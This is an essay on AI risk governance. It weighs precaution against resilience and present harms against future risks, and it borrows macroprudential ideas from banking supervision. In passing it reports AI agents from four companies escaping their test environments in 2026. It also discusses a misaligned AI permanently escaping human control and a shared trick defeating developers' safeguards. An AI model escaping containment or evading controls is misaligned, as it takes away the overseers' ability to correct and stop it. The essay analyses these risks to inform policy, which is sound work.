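The agency looked for false alarms to include in the first volume but found none with strong enough evidence, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that people had called needless alarms in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They judged that governments had regulated a nonexistent or minor risk in only four of them. In many of the others, the risk was real, scientists had not settled the question, or no government had acted.

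One of the four was the American response to swine flu in 1976. The government vaccinated about 45 million people against an epidemic that never came, and the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of a paralysing nerve disorder for every 100,000 people who received it. Early action can therefore injure people as well as waste money.

The 88 cases were ones that critics of regulation had complained about, not a sample of all warnings, so four out of 88 is not the rate at which warnings prove false. The result is good evidence that critics exaggerated the number of false alarms. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if governments acted on every warning, including the many forgotten ones that they rightly ignored.

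AI also differs from most of these hazards because warnings about losing control of it rest largely on arguments about future systems, whereas doctors and factory inspectors could see workers falling ill from asbestos dust. A closer comparison is the 1974 warning that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. Chemists predicted this from laboratory results 11 years before other scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, and governments agreed to limit the gases in 1987. So a theoretical warning can be right, and governments can act on it in time. But the chemists could test each reaction in a laboratory, and nobody can test a prediction about how AI systems and governments will treat one another in 2040 that way.

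### When recovery is impossible

The hazards in the agency's reports killed many people, but societies survived and could study their mistakes. The AI Futures Project wants to be prepared for a world in which people get "exactly one chance" to handle the biggest risk. An irreversible catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening each year would have about a 39% chance of happening within 50 years, and nobody could use the first case to prevent a second. The group also doubts that defensive AI would help, because if every advanced system is misaligned, the defenders' systems are dangerous too.

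Supporters of resilience can answer that many of their measures take effect before a catastrophe. Someone who wants to start a pandemic has to obtain materials, use special equipment and master practical skills. If three separate checks each stop half of all attempts, only one attempt in eight gets through. More would get through if AI helped attackers past all three checks, but each check would still be an obstacle.

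Resilience also suits Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating harm, because a society that repairs damage quickly enough may never collapse. Kapoor and Narayanan add that restrictions can fail too. If a technical advance made powerful models cheap to train, a country that had relied on keeping them scarce would have no other defence.

These answers do not cover an AI that has permanently escaped human control and can defeat any attempt to stop it. Backups and compensation funds would be useless against such a system, so only prevention could help. Collingridge's advice leads to the same conclusion, because releasing the system would be the hardest decision to correct. It is reasonable to demand evidence of safety before making the few decisions that could lead to this outcome, and to rely more on resilience where people could recover.

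Some recent proposals combine restrictions on AI models with investment in resilience. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for both, including compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release and a debate about putting the most dangerous abilities off limits. The AI Futures Project considers Kapoor and Narayanan "maybe 75% allies", since both sides want more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Testing and resilience depend on each other. If other developers match a new model within a few months, delaying its release protects a hospital only if staff use those months to repair the hospital's systems.

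## How should effort be divided between present harms and future risks?

A hospital's few AI specialists can spend the next three months preparing its systems for attackers with better AI models, or finding out why its scan-reading software misses more tumours in some groups of patients than in others. They don't have time to do both properly. Regulators, developers and research funders face the same choice with larger budgets, and people who study AI have argued about it since at least 2016.

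### Present harms first

People who want present harms to come first can point to victims. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024), a law review article mainly about future dangers, lists harms that have already happened. Tools that predict reoffending have shown racial bias, chatbots in medical settings have encouraged self-harm, and trading algorithms have caused financial turmoil. Staff often know how to fix such faults and can check within months whether the fix worked, as the company with the hiring tool did.

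Someone can also be held responsible for present harms. A rejected job applicant can sue the employer, and a regulator can fine the vendor of the hiring tool. But if a company promises to study a danger it expects in 2040, nobody can check for years whether the study did any good, and the promise may cost far less than repairing a product it sells today. Regulators also gain experience from ordinary cases. An agency that can't make an employer explain a hiring tool will probably struggle to deal with a developer whose model has escaped from a test.

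These arguments show that work on present harms does a lot of good, but the next euro could still do more good elsewhere, especially once staff have corrected the worst and easiest faults.

### Future risks first

The opposite case, for working on future risks now, rests on scale, irreversibility and time. Kolt imagines attackers who exploit a flaw in AI systems that control air traffic, killing thousands of people and setting off a war, which no compensation could make up for. Preventing a harm can also be much cheaper than repairing it, and it leaves later governments free to choose a different policy. If a safeguard takes five years to build and the danger will arrive in six, work has to start within a year, however remote the danger looks now.

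Future victims can't sue, complain or vote, and companies don't pay for most of the damage those victims would suffer. Kolt therefore expects the market to neglect large-scale harm, and wrote in 2024 that far more resources had gone into addressing well-documented harms than dangers to infrastructure or democracy. Kolt also criticised an early draft of the EU's AI Act, but the final version does more about large-scale risks.

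Under Kolt's five principles, regulators should try to anticipate large-scale harm, use varied measures that won't all fail for the same reason, automate oversight so that it can grow with AI, keep testing new kinds of regulation, and give extra weight to the worst outcomes when comparing costs and benefits. The last principle is the most relevant to budgets, but it doesn't specify how much extra weight to give.

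The title of Kolt's article also overstates what anyone can do. Nassim Taleb, who popularised the term "black swan", used it for an extreme event that nothing in the past convincingly points to. If regulators can describe a danger well enough to prepare for it, it isn't quite a black swan. Kolt's advice works best for dangers that people can already describe but have not yet experienced, while resilience is better protection against dangers they can't yet describe.

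Early work can also be wasted if it addresses the wrong problem. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said in 2015 that he didn't worry about advanced AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. People had never been there, so they could not work on the problem productively. This objection has become much weaker because AI agents from four companies got out of their test environments in 2026, so engineers can now study real failures of control.

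### Does the division itself mislead?

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects appear, how certain they are, and how extreme they could be. People often assume that the answers go together, so that "near-term" means present systems with immediate, well-understood effects, and "long-term" means advanced systems with distant, uncertain and extreme ones.

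The loss of radiologists' skills falls between present harms and future risks. Ordinary present-day software could cause it, but the main harm might take fifteen years to appear. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers have neglected such cases, along with changes that current trends could bring to whole sectors within five to ten years.

The labels can also hide what people disagree about. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued that superhuman AI was no threat because experts in a survey did not expect it soon. Two critics replied that Bostrom had never assumed it would come soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the real disagreement was about whether work on the problem was important and likely to succeed at that time. Other disputes concern values, such as whether people alive today have a stronger claim to help than people not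 yet born.

Some writers argue that present harms and future catastrophes share causes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes ways in which today's AI could make other existential risks worse, in addition to the harm it already does. Shared causes can also lie within companies. If competition leads a developer to release a chatbot before anyone has tested it for bias, the same pressure could lead it to release a dangerous model too early. An inspector with access to the developer's test results could help with both problems.

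This is a good reason to look for shared remedies, but some measures address only present harms or only future risks, so someone still has to decide how much to spend on each. Audits of hiring software can help job applicants, for example, while preventing a biological attack takes separate measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

### Do warnings about the future distract people?

A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI already poses risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes the editorial and asks why people shouldn't care about both. Supporters of the editorial can answer that attention is limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

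The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms has several steps, and each could fail. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers one version, in which such talk increases hype and investment, and these draw attention away from present harms. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and rapid development then made more people worry about extinction. But it accepts that technology executives could distract from current harms by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves.

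Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives make the public less concerned about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would all read alike. Participants then rated which harms AI could cause, how likely these were within ten years and how serious they would be.

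The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. But people did not become consistently less worried about immediate harms such as bias, false information and job losses. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

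One sign of distraction came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for testing many hypotheses, this difference narrowly missed the usual significance level. In the larger third experiment, their rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. The plausible range for that experiment, calculated from the published figures, runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, at least just after people read a few headlines.

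Hoes says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. Attention to present harms may even draw attention to long-term risks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, reports that concern about AI rises when campaigns talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. It also reports that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting public engagement.

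None of this settles whether spending on one kind of risk reduces spending on the other. A person can rate two dangers nine out of ten, but an agency with ten inspectors can't assign all ten to both. If it moves five of them from hiring software to biological weapons, it will investigate fewer hiring tools, even if the public is as worried about bias as before. But alarm about extinction might persuade a government to hire five more inspectors, and then none would have to stop working on bias.

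The officials, editors and funders who set budgets also differ from the people in the experiments, because they follow a subject for years and answer to ministers, owners or donors. In 2025 the US government gave its AI testing centre a new remit that emphasised standards and innovation, and the centre concentrated its evaluations on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. That was a political decision, and a survey of the public could not have detected its effect on other work. A better test of whether future risks distract from present harms would be to compare budgets, staff and investigations at the same agencies before and after future risks became prominent.

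### Dividing a budget of 100 units

A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a government has 100 units of money and spends x on present harms and y on future risks:

present loss averted = 100 × (1 − e^(−0.05x))

future loss averted = L × (1 − e^(−0.05y))

Each unit of spending averts about 5% of the remaining loss, so the first units avert the most. L is the expected loss from future risks that the work could prevent, on the same scale as the 100 units of present loss.

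The government has found the best split when the last unit of money averts the same loss on either side, since otherwise it could gain by moving a unit across. That happens when:

y = 50 + 10 × ln(L ÷ 100)

Future risks should then get about 27% of the budget if L is 10, 50% if L is 100 and 73% if L is 1,000. The table gives the total loss averted by different splits.

| Share for future risks | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
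|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 27% | **105** | 171 | 838 |
| 50% | 101 | **184** | 1,010 |
| 73% | 84 | 171 | **1,048** |

The best share depends on L, the number people know least about. Each tenfold increase in L moves 23 units of the budget to future risks. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. If the two groups agreed on everything else, their best budgets would differ by about 21 units. Someone who believes L is above about 15,000 would spend nothing on present harms.

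An equal split does well in this table, never falling more than 4% below the best result, because 50 units avert 92% of the loss on either side. Real problems may be harder to reduce. If each unit spent on future risks averted only 1% of the remaining loss, their best share would fall from 27% to 18% when L is 10, but rise from 73% to 95% when L is 1,000, because much of the loss would still be left to avert. A problem's difficulty can therefore justify spending either less or more on it, depending on L.

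### How the horizon changes the answer

L also depends on how far ahead people look. Suppose a future harm would cause 50 units of harm a year from the sixth year on, and this year's work on present harms affects only this year. A minister who considers only the next two years would set L at zero and spend everything on present harms. With a ten-year horizon, L would be 250, and future risks would get about 59% of the budget. With a thirty-year horizon, L would be 1,250, and their share would be about 75%.

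The time horizon can strongly affect which risks people prioritize. The World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,300 people about 33 global risks for its *Global Risks Report 2026*, and the rankings differed between time horizons.

| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Economic conflict between countries | 1 | 19 |
| False and misleading information | 2 | 4 |
| Extreme weather | 4 | 1 |
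| Inequality | 7 | 7 |
| Economic downturn | 11 | 24 |
| Loss of biodiversity | 26 | 2 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 30 | 5 |

A government that prepared only for the top ten risks would ignore AI if it used the two-year list but give it high priority if it used the ten-year list, although the same people supplied both rankings. AI rises more places between the two lists than any other risk.

The rankings also depend on how the question was asked. When respondents named the single top risk for 2026, 4% chose adverse outcomes of AI, which was enough to place it eighth. The two-year and ten-year lists rank risks by severity scores instead, so a worried minority has less influence. The Forum also suggests that some respondents may have treated AI as part of other risks, such as war or false information. The rankings record opinion, so they are evidence of people's priorities but only weak evidence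 of which harms will occur.

### Rules for a budget when nobody knows L

A government can make its budget less sensitive to one guess, for example by reserving at least 30% for present harms and at least 30% for future risks. In the model, this rule would reduce the loss averted by less than 0.1% if L were 10 or 1,000, and by about 2% if L were 100,000. By contrast, a government that spent everything on future risks when L was 10 would avert 10 units of loss instead of 105. The drawback is that a department with guaranteed money has less reason to show that its work succeeds.

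The government could also pay for better information. Suppose L is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000. A study that established the right figure in time to change the split would be worth up to about a tenth of the budget. Few studies could do that, since months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the tournament's forecasters. It may be easier to learn which measures work. Kolt suggests paying people who find dangerous flaws in AI systems, offering different rewards to groups chosen at random, and secretly planting some flaws to see whether anyone finds them.

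The government could instead limit catastrophic outcomes by requiring its work on future risks to remove 90% of the preventable danger. In the model, it would then set aside 46 units for that work, whatever the value of L. Because it would set aside the same amount even for a trivial danger, officials would have to decide which dangers deserve such a limit.

Kolt discusses a stronger rule called maximin, under which policymakers choose the option with the best worst case. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers it generally unsuitable for public policy but useful when nobody can assign probabilities and a catastrophe is possible. In the table, the worst case is always the last column, so maximin would favour the 73% share. If somebody added a column with L at 100,000, maximin would give the whole budget to future risks. The rule needs no probabilities, but its result depends on the worst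 scenario that people agree to include.

Measures that address both present harms and future risks are the easiest to defend. If a team of government model testers is 60% as effective as specialists in each area, each unit of funding for the team achieves as much as 0.6 units spent on each kind of specialist, or 1.2 units in total. When the rest of the budget is already well divided, such a measure is worth funding if its two percentages add up to more than 100. This test doesn't require knowing L. Incident reporting, whistleblower protection and access for inspectors are plausible candidates. But almost any project can claim to serve both purposes, so funders should ask for evidence of each percentage.

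### Who should do which work?

Having different organisations take on different tasks removes part of the difficulty. Bank supervisors have long experience of this. In 2000 Andrew Crockett, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, explained the division in a speech to supervisors. Firm-level (microprudential) supervision is meant to stop individual banks from failing, mainly to protect their depositors. System-level (macroprudential) supervision is meant to limit the damage to the economy when many banks get into trouble together.

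*Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (Crockett, 2000) gives an example of how the two dimensions can conflict. In a recession, a careful bank lends less. If every bank does so, businesses can't borrow, the recession deepens and more of the banks' existing customers fail to repay. A supervisor who looked at each bank separately would approve of its caution and miss the combined effect.

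The two tasks also need different time horizons. Banks commonly measured the risk of bad loans over one year. Crockett wanted supervisors to consider a whole cycle of boom and recession, because the danger grows during the boom, when the usual indicators look best. Supervisors could then make banks build up reserves before a recession without having to predict when it would come.

He suspected that most supervisors still focused more on single firms. The law often required them to protect depositors, their tools acted on individual banks, and the public blamed them when a bank failed. An AI regulator would face similar pressure. If the same office handles complaints about chatbots and monitors how many hospitals depend on one provider, the complaints will usually take priority because they arrive every day and come from identifiable people. A separate team with its own budget would help protect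 the monitoring, and would be a practical way to apply the reserved minimum.

A sensible division would follow who has the information and who can act on it.

| Work | Who is well placed to do it |
|---|---|
| Correcting bias or a data leak in one product | The organisation that uses it, with its supplier |
| Testing a new model for dangerous abilities | The developer, checked by government testers |
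| Finding out how many firms rely on one provider | The regulator of that industry |
| Measuring skills over many years | Education and health authorities |
| Comparing risks across industries and countries | A national coordinator, working with foreign counterparts |

Some of the powers useful for managing AI risk belong to organisations that don't see it as their job. SUERF's *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* recommends competition and consumer protection policies alongside changes to financial regulation, partly because a few dominant suppliers and near-identical models could make financial crises worse. Crockett had seen the same difficulty in banking, where tax authorities, accountants and central banks controlled some of the tools supervisors needed.

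Understanding the division was not enough to prevent a crisis. In *Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability*, Crockett's successor, Knight (2006), welcomed progress on system-level supervision but still saw analytical, institutional and political obstacles. The global financial crisis came to a head two years later. Many of the system-level rules that banks now face, such as extra reserves in good times and stricter requirements for the largest banks, came only afterwards.

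### The Financial Stability Board's warning

On 31 August 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, published a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors from its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England. Bailey warned that the most advanced AI models could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks. He wrote that this could damage confidence across the whole market, "especially due to highly concentrated third-party service providers". Vasques (2026), in *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*, also quotes the letter's warning that a country with weak defences or slow recovery could endanger other countries.

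The letter's advice covers both levels. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026), banks should repair weaknesses faster and be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning on empty machines. Each bank can do this by itself, but no single bank can make a shared technology provider resilient for everyone or decide when a developer releases a model. The FSB's members supervise finance, not AI developers, so Bailey asked governments to support the safe release of AI models.

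Nagaraj and Lee's *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* explains why banks left to protect themselves would do too little. A bank that pays for a safeguard gets only part of the benefit, because the banks connected to it become safer too. The more connections it has, the larger the part that goes to others. In their theoretical model, monitoring and later detection can't remove the shared part of the risk, so regulators have to change the structure in advance, for example by making banks less dependent on the same systems. This conclusion is stronger than that of Bailey, who also emphasized recovery. By contrast, under the American bank regulator's AI framework, banks need not add up their AI risk.

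### Where the comparison with banking fails

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, argues that most current AI governance resembles firm-level supervision because it assesses one model or release at a time. Mehta proposes a government coordinator that would collect reports from the leading developers, initially about models they use internally. For example, if the same trick defeated two developers' safeguards within a short period, the coordinator would investigate a shared weakness. Developers would face stricter controls when AI abilities were advancing quickly across the industry, much as banks build reserves in a boom.

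One of the proposed measurements is a score for how much damage a model could do:

score = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1. If a developer connects an unchanged model to ten times as many systems, its score can rise tenfold, even though the model would be no closer to a threshold based only on ability. But Mehta defines reach relative to the most widely used model, so if every model's reach doubled in the same year, no score would rise, although total exposure would double. A coordinator would need a fixed reference point for the same reason that developers need one when they measure marginal risk.

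Mehta lists several ways the comparison with banks fails. Auditors can check a bank's balance sheet, but nobody can audit an AI model's abilities in the same way. Investors constantly reassess a bank's risk through market prices, and AI developers face no equivalent. Credit cycles last for years, while AI abilities can change within weeks or months, which leaves supervisors little time to think. Central banks can lend money to stop a banking panic, but no institution has an emergency tool that would reliably stop a misaligned AI system from spreading. Formal scores and ratios could therefore give false assurance. Mehta acknowledges this danger and hopes to reduce it through trials and exercises.

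A powerful coordinator could also misuse its position, for example by using safety reports for surveillance or by punishing developers that a government dislikes. Mehta recommends legal limits on how officials use the data, independent oversight, and an expiry date for the coordinator's powers unless lawmakers renew them.

Crockett's advice about single failures is the hardest part to apply to AI. He thought supervisors should let a bank fail occasionally, because deposit insurance can repay its customers and the threat of failure makes other banks careful. But insurance can't restore the career a wrongly rejected applicant lost, and one escaped model or AI-assisted biological attack could be a catastrophe even if no other company failed. Attention to the whole system can partly replace attention to each firm in banking, but an AI regulator that moved its best inspectors from individual models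 to the wider system could miss the most dangerous model.
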